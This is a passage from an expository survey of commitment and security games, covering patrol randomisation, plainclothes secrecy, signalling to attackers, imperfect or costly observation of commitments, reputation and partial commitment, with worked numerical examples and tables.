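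This step requires that a resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any smaller part of that group, so that the defender can reduce coverage of one target without reducing coverage of others. This holds for airport checkpoints, which cover one road each, and Korzhyk and colleagues say it also holds for port patrols. They show that, except for some borderline payoffs, a defender has only one such strategy if its resources are interchangeable and can each cover any single target.

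Where the condition holds, planning for an attacker who watches gives the same patrol odds as the equilibrium against an attacker who can't. The agencies would therefore have needed the same odds if no one had been watching, and their gain came from dropping predictable schedules and weighing the targets correctly. In the airport game, the defender does slightly better when it is watched. An attacker who sees that the terminal is covered just over two thirds of the time goes to the car park, and the defender loses about 2. In equilibrium, an attacker who can't see the odds chooses the terminal one time in four, and the defender loses 2.25.

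An attacker who watches also needs to know less. It needs only its own payoffs and the odds that each target is covered, whereas an attacker who plays its equilibrium strategy without watching must also know the defender's payoffs, because they determine how often it should choose each target. The result assumes that the attacker knows about all the defender's resources, so it does not apply when some are disguised, such as undercover officers.

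### When it does make a difference

Air marshals fly tours that return to where they started, so they can't always guard one flight without guarding another. A marshal could pose as an ordinary passenger on some flights, but the attacker would have to believe the marshal would not intervene in a hijacking, which is not very plausible.

Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong in a game with four targets and one patrol that can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

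| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded / unguarded | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker, guarded / unguarded | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attack to come at target 1. Guarding the first pair more often lowers target 1's value to the attacker faster than target 2's, so the best commitment is to guard that pair only half the time. Targets 1 and 2 are then each worth 3.5 to the attacker, who attacks target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. Without observation, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, because the attacker never goes there. It always guards the first pair, the attacker attacks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

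Such cases seem to be unusual. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. When the attacker hit one target and each patrol covered two or three, the best commitment was not an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in no games when there were enough possible schedules. That is reassuring for air marshals, who mostly fly pairs of flights and have many schedules to choose from.

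The agreement breaks down much more often when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as the bombers of the Madrid trains did in 2004. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender has one guard for three targets and the attacker hits two. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is hit unguarded and 10 if it is hit guarded. For each of the other targets, the loss is 3 if unguarded and nothing if guarded. Guarding target 1 hardly reduces the damage there, but it can lead a watching attacker to go elsewhere. The defender's best commitment is to guard target 1 two thirds of the time. The attacker then hits the other two, and the defender loses 5 on average. Guarding target 1 can't deter an attacker who isn't watching, so in equilibrium the defender leaves it unguarded, the attacker always hits it, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

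A defender that doesn't know whether the attacker is watching can compare how much it would lose by guessing wrong each way. If it guards target 1 two thirds of the time and the attacker isn't watching, it loses about 12.8 instead of 12.5. If it plays the equilibrium strategy and the attacker is watching, it loses 12.5 instead of 5. In the four-target game, the first mistake adds 0.5 to the loss and the second adds 11.5. In both games it is much safer to assume that the attacker is watching, though two examples don't prove a rule.

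Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a model in which the attacker has a known probability of seeing the odds. If a strategy is both the best commitment and an equilibrium strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy in this model, whatever that probability is. If the best commitment is not an equilibrium strategy, the right strategy may differ from both.

### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR and IRIS assume that the attacker always picks its best target. PROTECT replaced this assumption with quantal response, a model from behavioural economics in which people usually choose better options and make large mistakes less often than small ones. The probability of attacking a target is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the attacker's expected payoff there. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker gets closer to always choosing the best target. With a λ of 1.5,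 the value used in Boston, a target whose expected payoff is 1 higher than another's is about 4.5 times as likely to be attacked.

In the airport game, the best commitment against a perfect attacker makes the two targets equally attractive. An attacker who follows quantal response would then choose each half the time, and the defender would lose 2.5 on average. If the guard is instead at the terminal three quarters of the time, the defender loses 2.25 wherever the attack comes, so this is its maximin strategy. It is also very close to the best coverage when λ is 1.5. Against a perfect attacker, the defender loses 0.25 more with this strategy than with the best commitment, which is a fairly small loss for protection against an imperfect attacker.

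An and colleagues found the same advantage in simulations for Boston, and it grew when they allowed for crews missing some patrols. When a defender plans for a perfect attacker, several targets end up tied as its worst case, so a few missed patrols are likely to make at least one of them worse. The simulated attackers followed quantal response, so the simulations couldn't show whether real attackers do. The case that they do rests on laboratory experiments, in which quantal response predicted people's choices better than competing models did. In the pirate experiments too, guarding strategies that accounted for people's mistakes did even better than ARMOR's against some players.

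An and colleagues considered values of λ from 0.5 to 4, a range based partly on advice from Coast Guard experts, and chose the one that performed best on average across that range. They describe choosing λ as a complex issue for future work. Data on real attacks would help where there are enough attacks, as with poaching, but an attacker who knows the defender is learning from its behaviour has a reason to fake its preferences.

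## When does hiding part of a strategy beat revealing it?

Police forces put some officers in uniform and others in plain clothes. Disguising officers looks like a waste if a defender loses nothing by letting attackers study its patrols. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) explains the use of plain-clothes officers by dropping the basic security game's assumption that the attacker knows how many patrols the defender has.

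A defender can hide three kinds of information: a fact about its situation, such as how many patrols it has today; its odds, meaning how often it guards each place; and the draw, meaning where the patrols are right now. The agencies that used ARMOR and IRIS hid the draw and assumed that attackers would work out the odds. There is little reason to hide the odds, because against a single well-informed follower a leader does at least as well when its odds are public. The case for plainclothes patrols therefore has to rest on hiding a fact about the defender's situation.

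### A station with a second patrol

In Guo and colleagues' example, a police station protects three districts, A, B and C. It has one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker gains 12 from striking an unguarded A or B, 2 from striking an unguarded C, and nothing from striking a guarded district. The station loses whatever the attacker gains.

Suppose first that the station shows every patrol it has and that the attacker learns the odds. With one patrol, the station does best to split its time equally between A and B. The attacker expects 6 from either of them and 2 from C, so the station loses 6. With two patrols, the station can cover A and B seven eighths of the time each and C a quarter of the time, which adds up to two patrols. The attacker then expects 12 × 1/8 = 1.5 from A or B and 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 from C, so the station loses 1.5. It would lose 2 if it guarded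 A and B all the time, because the attacker would go to C.

Now suppose that on days with two patrols the station always puts one of them in plain clothes. The attacker sees a single patrol every day, so he still thinks one and two patrols are equally likely. The station guards both A and B on days with two patrols and splits its time evenly between them on days with one. A strike on A or B then succeeds one time in four and is worth 3 on average, while a strike on C is worth 2. The attacker therefore chooses between A and B at random. The station expects to lose nothing on days with two patrols and 6 on days with one.

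Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The attacker has no option worth more than 3. The station with two patrols already gets the best result the game allows. The station with one patrol faces an attacker who is equally likely to strike A or B, so it loses 6 on average whichever one it patrols.

Hiding the second patrol is worth 1.5 on the days when the station has one, because the station no longer needs to guard C. An attacker who knew there were two patrols would strike C, but an attacker who thinks there may be only one still prefers A and B. The attacker knows that the station disguises its second patrol and how often it has one, but can't tell on which days.

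A station can gain from hiding even when it has enough patrols to guard everything. In an earlier version, *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games*, Guo and colleagues give an example with two districts in which an attacker pays a fine if caught. An attacker who sees two patrols expects to be caught in either district, so it chooses the one with the lower fine, which earns the station 2. An attacker who sees only one patrol sometimes tries the other district, so a station that hides its second patrol earns 2.8 on average.

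### One payoff reverses the result

Suppose the station also earns 8 for catching an attacker in C, and everything else stays the same. The attacker's payoffs are unchanged, so coverage of 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4 still makes the three districts equally attractive to it. The station now prefers an attack on C, and it can draw one by publishing its odds and guarding C slightly less. It then catches the attacker a quarter of the time and earns 8 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5. Hiding the second patrol still earns 0, since an attacker who sees one patrol never goes to C. On days with one patrol, the station loses 6 either way.

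Guo and colleagues concluded that hiding part of a strategy beats revealing it when a game is close to zero-sum, and they proved a theorem for each side of the comparison.

They showed that in zero-sum games, a defender who can disguise its resources does at least as well in every equilibrium as it would by revealing them and publishing its odds, however many resources it has. The station with two patrols can cover the districts 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4 of the time, which limits its loss to 1.5 against any attacker. Commitment can't reduce the loss further in a zero-sum game, so the station must do at least as well in any equilibrium where it can disguise its patrols.

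Their other theorem covers games in which the same targets attract the attacker however many resources the defender has. Such games always have an equilibrium with disguises in which no defender does better than under public commitment. The theorem doesn't cover the police example, because a station known to have one patrol needs to protect only A and B, while a station known to have two must also protect C.

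Three equally valuable districts would satisfy the theorem's condition. If each is worth 12, one patrol covers each district a third of the time and two patrols cover each two thirds of the time. The attacker strikes all three equally often in both cases, so knowing the number of patrols would not change its behaviour, and the station gains nothing by hiding the number. If the station also earns 8 for a catch in one of the districts, it averages about −5.1 in this equilibrium. It can average −2 by publishing its patrol odds and drawing the attack to that district. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria in which hiding helps.

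To find when hiding beats public commitment, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight resources, 1,000 games for each setting. They made each of the defender's payoffs a weighted average of the zero-sum value and an unrelated random number, so a weight of 1 made the game zero-sum and a weight of 0 made the two sides' payoffs unrelated. Averaged over the possible numbers of resources, hiding did better than public commitment only when the weight was above about 0.93. Defenders with unusually few or many resources gained the most, probably because the attacker prepares for an average defender.

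Guo and colleagues argue that most security conflicts are nearly zero-sum, which would explain why police forces use both uniforms and plain clothes. But their boundary is very close to the zero-sum end. Adding a random component to the payoffs with a weight of only a tenth was enough to make public commitment better. A defender who cares about the cost of its patrols, or would much rather be attacked in one place than another, could easily be better off committing publicly too. Random payoffs are also weak evidence of where any real police force stands.

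### Announcing when to hide

Guo and colleagues compare a station that publishes both the number of patrols and its odds with one that publishes neither. The two cases they leave out, publishing only the number and publishing only the odds, show which kind of secrecy matters. The table gives the station's average over days with one patrol and days with two.

| | No reward for a catch in C | Reward of 8 for a catch in C |
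|---|---|---|
| Shows both patrols, publishes its odds | −3.75 | −2.75 |
| Shows both patrols, hides its odds | −3.75 | −3.375 |
| Disguises the second patrol, publishes its odds | −3 | −3 |
| Disguises the second patrol, hides its odds | −3 | −3 |

Publishing the odds never hurts the station, and when the reward is 8, the station does better if it also shows its patrols. Whether to disguise the second patrol depends on the payoffs. A station that publishes its whole policy, including when it disguises a patrol, can choose the better option in each game, getting −3 in one and −2.75 in the other. If it can't commit to anything, it disguises the patrol in both games and gets −3 in each.

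This holds beyond the example, and the reasoning resembles the proof that a leader loses nothing by committing.

1. Take any equilibrium in which the station disguises patrols by a rule it has not announced. In equilibrium the attacker has already worked out that rule and how the station deploys its patrols.
2. If the station now publishes both and binds itself to them, the attacker learns nothing new. Its beliefs after seeing a given number of patrols are the same, and so are its best replies.
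3. If the attacker is indifferent between several replies and chooses the one the station prefers, the station does at least as well as before. It may also find a better rule to publish.

So Guo and colleagues' result is consistent with the case for commitment. The station in their example gains from hiding a fact, and it would gain just as much if it announced, "We always disguise our second patrol when we have one," because the attacker would know the policy but still not know how many patrols there were that day.

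The argument compares averages over all days, and the rule that is best on average may not suit the station on a particular day. The station must also be bound to follow the rule. With the reward of 8, a station that has drawn the attacker to C would prefer to keep a patrol there all day and earn 8 for certain, and an attacker who suspected this would go elsewhere. In the zero-sum version the station has no such incentive to break the rule, so it can hide its second patrol successfully even if nobody believes its promises.

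In *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Xu, Freeman and colleagues (2016) study a leader who knows something the follower does not. The leader commits publicly to a strategy for each thing it might know and to a rule for what it will reveal. They point out that being able to send signals can never hurt such a leader, because it can always send one that carries no information. They also show that a single linear programme finds the best combination of strategy and rule. They expect leaders to keep to such rules to protect their reputations. When a leader plays repeatedly, followers can learn how its signals relate to its actions, and a leader who breaks the rule loses the use of its signals.

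Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) report that, in a homeland security model where the attacker knew everything relevant about the defender, truthful disclosure was at least as good as secrecy. When the defender had private information, secrecy or deception could be strictly better. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) examines when a defender should disclose correct information about its resources, incorrect information or none.

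### Revealing part of the truth

Instead of disguising every patrol, a defender can reveal information some of the time. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can help even when the defender is hiding only which patrol it randomly drew.

In their example, a defender has slightly fewer air marshals than it needs, say 9 for 20 equally important flights. An attack on an unguarded flight costs the defender 2 and earns the attacker 1. An attack on a guarded flight earns the defender 1 and costs the attacker 1. If the attacker stays away, both sides get 0. Using its odds alone, the defender does best by guarding each flight 45% of the time. The attacker then expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks, and the defender loses 0.65 on average. A tenth marshal would be enough to deter the attack.

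Xu and colleagues add a second stage. After the attacker has boarded a flight, but before it acts, the captain may announce that a marshal is on board. The defender publishes its rule in advance. The captain makes the announcement on every guarded flight and on 9 out of 11 unguarded ones. Passengers then hear it on 90% of flights, and it is true on half of those.

- An attacker who hears the announcement expects 0 from attacking. It stays away if the defender breaks the tie by making slightly fewer false announcements.
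- An attacker who hears nothing knows that the flight is unguarded. It attacks, and the defender loses 2.

The second case arises on 10% of flights, so the defender's average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.2, while the attacker's average gain stays at 0.1. Xu and colleagues prove that optimal signaling by the defender always leaves the attacker exactly as well off as it would have been without a signal. The defender gains because the two sides avoid fights that, on average, gained the attacker nothing and harmed the defender.

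The captain must stay silent on some unguarded flights. If the captain announced a marshal on every flight, the announcement would carry no information, and the attacker would go back to expecting 0.1 and attack. The announcement must also come after the attacker has chosen a flight. If the defender published the announcements for all 20 flights beforehand, at least one flight would be silent on about 89% of days, and the attacker would pick it. On the other days every flight would carry the announcement, so the attacker would learn nothing and attack anyway. The defender would lose about 1.85 on average, far more than if it had said nothing.

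Signals can deter an attacker in this way only if the ratio of the defender's loss from a successful attack to its gain from catching the attacker is larger than the ratio of the attacker's gain from success to its loss from being caught. For the flights, these ratios are 2 and 1. In a zero-sum game they are equal, so signals don't help.

When the defender's ratio is the smaller of the two, the defender can use signals to attract attackers instead. Suppose the defender loses only 1 if a decoy target is attacked unguarded and gains 2 from a catch, while the attacker wins or loses 1 as before. If the defender guards the decoy 60% of the time, the attacker stays away. But if the defender shows the guard a third of the times it is there, the target is guarded only half the time when no guard is visible. With a slight adjustment to break the tie, the attacker then strikes whenever it sees no guard,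 and the defender gains 0.4 on average.

*Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) applies the same idea to a hidden fact. A ranger knows from radio tags whether two rhinos are grazing in the lowlands or in the mountains that day, but a poacher does not. The rhinos graze on separate pastures in the same area, and the ranger guards one of the two at random. Suppose the rhinos choose the lowlands 55% of the time. If the ranger says nothing in public, the poacher finds a trip to the lowlands just worthwhile, and the ranger loses 2.75 on average. If she reveals the rhinos' location every day, she loses 5. The best rule is to reveal the location on 2 out of 11 lowland days and give the same uninformative interview on all other days. After an uninformative interview, both areas are equally likely, so a trip is no longer worthwhile to the poacher, and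 the ranger's average loss falls to 0.5.

The two approaches agree about zero-sum games. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that a defender in such a game should reveal none of its private information, as Guo and colleagues' station does when it always disguises its second patrol. In simulations of nearly 2,500 random games, disclosure helped more as the two sides' payoffs became less opposed. Rabinovich and colleagues also find that a defender with no private information should reveal nothing if the attacker receives all its information before choosing a target. This result does not apply to Xu and colleagues' captain, because the attacker hears the announcement after choosing a flight.

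### Secrecy that an opponent expects

The captain's announcement is false half the time, but it doesn't depend on the attacker believing a lie. Rabinovich and colleagues call their scheme "openly manipulative." The attacker knows that the defender designed the messages to exploit it, but follows them because it would do worse by ignoring them. Guo and colleagues' attacker also knows that plainclothes patrols exist. This kind of secrecy keeps working after the opponent has learned the policy.

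Deception that relies on a naive opponent gives no extra benefit against one who knows about it. Suppose the station in the police example parks an empty patrol car on the street whenever it has only one real patrol, so that the attacker always counts two. An attacker who mistakes the empty car for a patrol finds all three districts equally attractive, and if that attacker chooses C, the station loses 2 instead of 6. An attacker who knows about the empty cars ignores the count and treats one patrol and two as equally likely every day. The station then averages −3, the same as when it disguises its second patrol, because the empty car now does no more than conceal the number of patrols.

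The answer therefore depends heavily on what a study assumes the attacker knows. Guo and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of missile defence for assuming that the attacker doesn't know the defender can hide anything, and so has no reason to revise its beliefs. In *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) model both an attacker who knows the defender's exact deception strategy and one who doesn't. Computing the best deception is NP-hard in either case. A defender who plans for an attacker who doesn't know the strategy but faces one who does has hidden nothing.

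Opponents may also have private information. In *Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry*, Li and Zhu (2022) study a leader that hides the action it draws and commits to a signalling rule, while the follower privately knows its own payoffs. They conclude that the leader's information advantage outweighs the follower's.

All these schemes assume that the opponent draws correct conclusions from what it sees, and people may not. *Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) uses experiments with human participants to study signals for attackers who are not perfectly rational. The air marshal example is fairly safe against such mistakes. If attackers ignored the captain and attacked every time, the defender would lose 0.65 on average, the same as if the captain had never spoken. If half of those who heard the announcement attacked anyway, the defender would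 lose about 0.43. A hidden patrol is less safe, because the station leaves C unguarded on the assumption that the attacker prefers A and B. An attacker who correctly guessed that there were two patrols that day would go to C and gain 2.

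## Does commitment still pay when others see it imperfectly?

The results so far assume that the follower sees the leader's commitment exactly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) concluded that the advantage of moving first disappears if the follower's view is almost perfect but occasionally wrong.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) lists the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which are the U/D game's payoffs plus constants that don't change how anyone should play. The row player commits to U or D, and the column player then receives a signal of that action that is correct 99% of the time.

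1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the row player always commits to D. In equilibrium the column player's expectations are correct, so it is certain of D before the signal arrives.
2. If the signal says U, the column player concludes that the signal is wrong, because signals sometimes err and the row player never chooses U. It still plays R.
3. Since the column player plays R after either signal, the row player can switch to U and earn 3 instead of 2. Always committing to D is therefore not an equilibrium.
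4. If the row player always chooses U, the column player answers every signal with L, and switching to D would earn the row player 0. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the row player earns 1, as it would if both moved at once.

The argument holds even if the signal is wrong one time in a million. It fails only when the signal is perfect, because a signal of U then proves that the row player chose U.

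### An equilibrium in which the leader sometimes defects

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the row player usually chooses D and occasionally U. When observation errors are rare, the outcome of this equilibrium is close to that of perfect commitment.

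Suppose the row player chooses U 1% of the time, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A signal of U is then equally likely to be true or false, so a column player who sees one is indifferent between L and R. If the column player responds with L about half the time, the row player earns the same from U as from D and is willing to mix them. The formulas for this equilibrium in Huck and Müller (1998), *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the following numbers for the U/D game.

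| Accuracy of the signal | How often the row player chooses D | How often the column player answers a U signal with R | Row player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 1.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 1.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 1.50 |

Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. A third equilibrium resembles play without commitment. When the signal is 99% accurate, the row player in this third equilibrium chooses D only 1% of the time and earns about 1.01.

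Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the commitment outcome. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) report in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* that Oechssler and Schlag found almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the outcome without commitment. For games with more than two players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small errors in observation always leave at least one outcome of the error-free game nearly intact, barring coincidences in the payoffs.

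Bagwell's argument applies less to a leader that commits to odds than to one that commits to an action. His result requires the follower to have a single best reply to whatever the leader does, but a commitment to even odds in the U/D game leaves the column player indifferent, so it loses nothing by choosing between L and R based on its estimate of the odds. Suppose its estimates of the chance of U are typically off by one percentage point. If it plays R whenever its estimate is below about 53% and L otherwise, the row player's best choice is still even odds, which earns the row player almost the full Stackelberg value of 2.5.

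### When looking costs something

Sometimes a follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only by paying, as a firm pays for market research or an agent pays to run a copy of an AI system before dealing with it. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that even a tiny cost has the same effect as a tiny error. A column player that is certain of D has no reason to pay, and a row player that knows the column player won't look will choose U.

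Randomising restores the advantage here too. Suppose looking lowers the column player's payoff by 0.01. The row player can choose U 1% of the time, so that the information gained by looking is worth 0.01 to the column player. The column player then looks half the time and otherwise plays R. The row player earns 2 from D, and from U it earns 1 or 3 with equal probability, which also averages 2. It would earn the same if the column player always looked and lost nothing by doing so.

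This remedy isn't available in every game. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies contests, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize, such as a favourable law. Effort is a matter of degree, and under the paper's assumptions the leader has exactly one best level of effort, however likely it thinks it is to be watched. The leader therefore never randomises, so the follower can work out what it did without paying to look. As a result, the advantage of moving first vanishes in every equilibrium, however small the cost of looking.

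In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extend the result to many standard games, including von Stackelberg's duopoly. If the second firm must pay anything at all to see the first firm's output, both firms produce 40 and the first earns 1,600 instead of 1,800.

The leader keeps its advantage if the follower can learn something it could not have predicted. Morgan and Várdy compare contests with tournaments, in which the follower can pay to see what the leader's effort achieved. A long jumper may know how hard a rival will try and still want to know how far the rival jumped. Because chance affects the distance, looking is worth a small fee, and the leader keeps its whole advantage if the fee is low enough. Pelosse (2024) finds in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* that the advantage also survives in contests if the follower can choose how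 precise a signal to buy, because an equilibrium in mixed strategies then exists.

### Why a little uncertainty restores the advantage

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer conclude more generally that when a follower is free to ignore the leader's choice, a commitment benefits the leader only if the follower gains something from seeing it. In Bagwell's and Várdy's results, the follower gains nothing from seeing it because they are already certain what the leader will do. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider such certainty unrealistic, since a follower will usually have some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. They cite Maggi's 1999 work, which shows that the leader's private information can restore the advantage without deliberate randomising.

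Mistakes have the same effect. Suppose the row player means to choose D but slips and plays U 5% of the time. If the signal errs only 1% of the time, a U signal is more likely to come from a slip than a misreading, so the column player should answer it with L. The row player then has good reason to aim for D. If looking is accurate but carries a fee, the column player will look whenever the fee is below 0.05, the average gain from looking. Consistent with this, Morgan and Várdy find that commitment regains its value in models of imperfect rationality such as quantal response, which the Coast Guard's patrol software also uses.

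The advantage of commitment also survives when the follower sees the leader's choice only some of the time, provided the follower doesn't choose whether to look. Suppose the column player sees the row player's action perfectly half the time and otherwise sees nothing, and the row player doesn't know which will happen. If the column player plays R when it sees nothing, choosing U earns the row player 1 or 3 with equal chance, which averages 2, the same as D. If the chance of being seen is any higher, D is strictly better. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, the chance must be at least 75%. Sometimes seeing nothing is less harmful than sometimes seeing the wrong action, because a follower that sees U knows the leader chose it.

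### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim on 120 economics students in Berlin, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three levels of accuracy. They used the U/D game with the payoffs rescaled into German marks. In the sessions with errors, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, put it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower chose before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds and never met the same partner twice. Another 22 students later played ten rounds at 90% accuracy.

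| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders who committed in the first round | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's equilibrium describes inexperienced players fairly well when the signal was 90% accurate, but it fails for experienced ones. It also predicts that followers will learn to ignore the signal, but in the three sessions with errors, followers received 212 signals that the leader had committed and responded as if it had not in only 16 cases. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of accuracy and reaches the same conclusion.

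The leaders' final choices are statistically compatible with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but Huck and Müller offer the simpler explanation that followers trusted the signal and leaders learned that they did. In the U/D game, a row player facing such a follower at 99% accuracy earns 1.98 from D and 1.02 from U. The follower has little reason to stop trusting the signal, since against a leader that always commits it loses only 0.01 a round by doing so.

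The experiment was small, and each student had only two actions. Huck and Müller suspect that with more choices, play might settle somewhere between the outcomes with and without commitment. Oddly, fewer leaders committed in the last round when signals were perfect than when they were 99% accurate. Huck and Müller put this down to the students being bored with a game they already understood.

In 2004, Morgan and Várdy ran an experiment in which followers had to pay to see the leader's choice. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage when looking cost little and lost it when looking cost a lot. Theory that excludes randomising predicts that leaders lose their advantage whenever looking costs anything, so the experiment contradicts it only where the cost was low. In other experiments, followers saw the leader's choice only some of the time, and leaders did at least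 as well when the chance of being seen rose, roughly as theory predicts.

### A reputation can replace inspection

A follower that can't inspect the leader's policy may still know what the leader has done before. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a patient agent who meets a long series of short-lived partners can, without making any commitment, earn close to what it would earn by committing openly to its best single action. Their proof relies on the partners' doubt about what kind of agent they face, and the same kind of doubt undermines Bagwell's argument.

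Suppose one row player meets a new column player in every round of the U/D game, and each column player knows all the row player's past moves. The column players think there is a 1% chance that the row player is a fixed type that always plays D.

1. A column player chooses L only if it thinks D is no more likely than U.
2. If the row player then plays D, the next column player must at least double its estimate that it faces the fixed type, because the fixed type was certain to play D and the row player as a whole had at most an even chance of doing so.
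3. Starting from 1%, six doublings bring the estimate to 64%. Once it is above 50%, D is more likely than U whatever an ordinary row player would do, so every later column player chooses R.

A row player that always plays D therefore earns 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. Over 100 rounds it averages at least 1.88, compared with 1 without commitment. An ordinary row player can copy the fixed type, so it must earn at least this much in any equilibrium. If the column players had put the chance of a fixed type at one in a million, always playing D would earn 0 in at most 19 rounds.

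The row player must care enough about later rounds to accept the early losses. In this example, the guarantee exceeds 1 a round only if there are more than 12 rounds. The partners must assign the fixed type some probability, however small, and must respond to what they expect in the current round. A long-lived partner might hold out with L for many rounds to try to change the row player's behaviour, and the guarantee can then fail.

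Partners must also be able to see the agent's behavior regardless of their own actions. If customers who distrust a restaurant never eat there, they can't find out that the food has improved, so good cooking doesn't improve its reputation.

Earning more than the 2 that D brings requires a reputation for playing at particular odds, which is harder to establish because a record of ten rounds can prove that a row player has always played D but not that it tosses a fair coin. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to mixed strategies and noisy records in 1992, with the partners learning the odds over time. But Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that when the record is noisy, a reputation for behaviour the agent would rather abandon eventually fades, although the agent can benefit greatly from it for a long time first. Once partners are nearly convinced, they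 attribute a lapse to noise, so it does the agent little harm. The agent therefore lapses more often, and partners can eventually detect this from the record.

### Committing to part of a strategy

Some observers see one part of a leader's strategy perfectly and the rest not at all. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) gives the example of a fishing company whose rivals can see how many boats it sends out but not how much fish it plans to catch. The number of boats commits the company only to a maximum catch.

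Whether a limit of this kind helps depends on which way the leader is tempted to move. In von Stackelberg's duopoly, the leader wants the follower to expect an output of 60, but would produce less once the follower had settled on 30. A cap of 60 leaves the leader free to cut its output, so both firms produce 40, as they would without any commitment. With a machine that can't produce less than 60, the leader earns the full 1,800 although its exact output remains hidden. Any minimum between 40 and 80 earns the leader more than the 1,600 it would earn without commitment.

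Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the leader's options divide its possible actions into separate, unbroken ranges, its payoff always lies between what it would earn with no commitment and with full commitment. Other sets of options can leave it worse off than no commitment at all. In one of their examples, a firm would produce 5/11 of a unit without commitment. It can buy equipment that restricts its output to between 1/8 and 1/3, or turn the equipment down and produce either at most 1/8 or more than 1/3. If it turns the equipment down, its rival may expect it to produce only 1/8 and so produce more itself. Producing 1/8 is then the firm's best remaining choice, which makes the rival's expectation correct. To avoid this, the firm buys the equipment, produces 1/3 and earns about a third less than it would without commitment.

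This loss occurs only if the players settle on an equilibrium that is bad for the leader. If they always settle on the equilibrium the leader prefers, partial commitment never leaves the leader worse off than no commitment.

*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* considers the same problem when the leader can randomise and the follower sees only how often the leader uses each group of actions. The linear programme for a correlated equilibrium includes constraints that stop each player from gaining by switching actions. Full commitment removes all of the leader's constraints, whereas partial commitment removes only those on switching between groups. For example, a police force can commit to how often a patrol car visits a street, but if nobody can see whether the officers inside are searching for burglars or resting, they will do whichever they prefer. Splitting a group into smaller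 visible ones removes more constraints, so under this approach more visibility never lowers the leader's best payoff.

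## What must an agent know about others before it commits?

A leader must predict how the follower will respond to its odds, so it has to know something about what the follower wants. In the U/D game it needs to know this quite precisely, because its best commitment is at the point where a small misjudgement does the most harm.

### The cliff at the follower's indifference point

Suppose the row player plays U with probability p. As p rises to 0.5, the row player's payoff climbs slowly from 2 to 2.5. Just beyond p = 0.5, the column player switches to L and the row player's payoff drops to about 0.5. Garrido-Merchán plots this curve for his version of the game and notes that an optimum on a tie also makes numerical methods delicate.

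If the row player plays U with probability p, and the column player earns 1.1 rather than 1 for answering U with L, then L is worth 1.1p to the column player and R is worth 1 − p. The column player therefore switches to L at about p = 0.476. A row player that commits to p = 0.5 expects 2.5 but gets 0.5, because the column player answers with L. If the column player instead earns 0.9, it switches at about p = 0.526, and the row player gets 2.5 when it could have had 2.53. Underestimating the column player's payoff by 0.1 thus loses the row player almost 2, while overestimating it by 0.1 loses only 0.03.

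The row player can protect itself by staying some distance from the edge.

| Probability of U | Row player's payoff if the column player answers R | Row player's payoff if it answers L | Most that L against U can be worth to the column player before it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 2.49 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| 0.45 | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | No limit |

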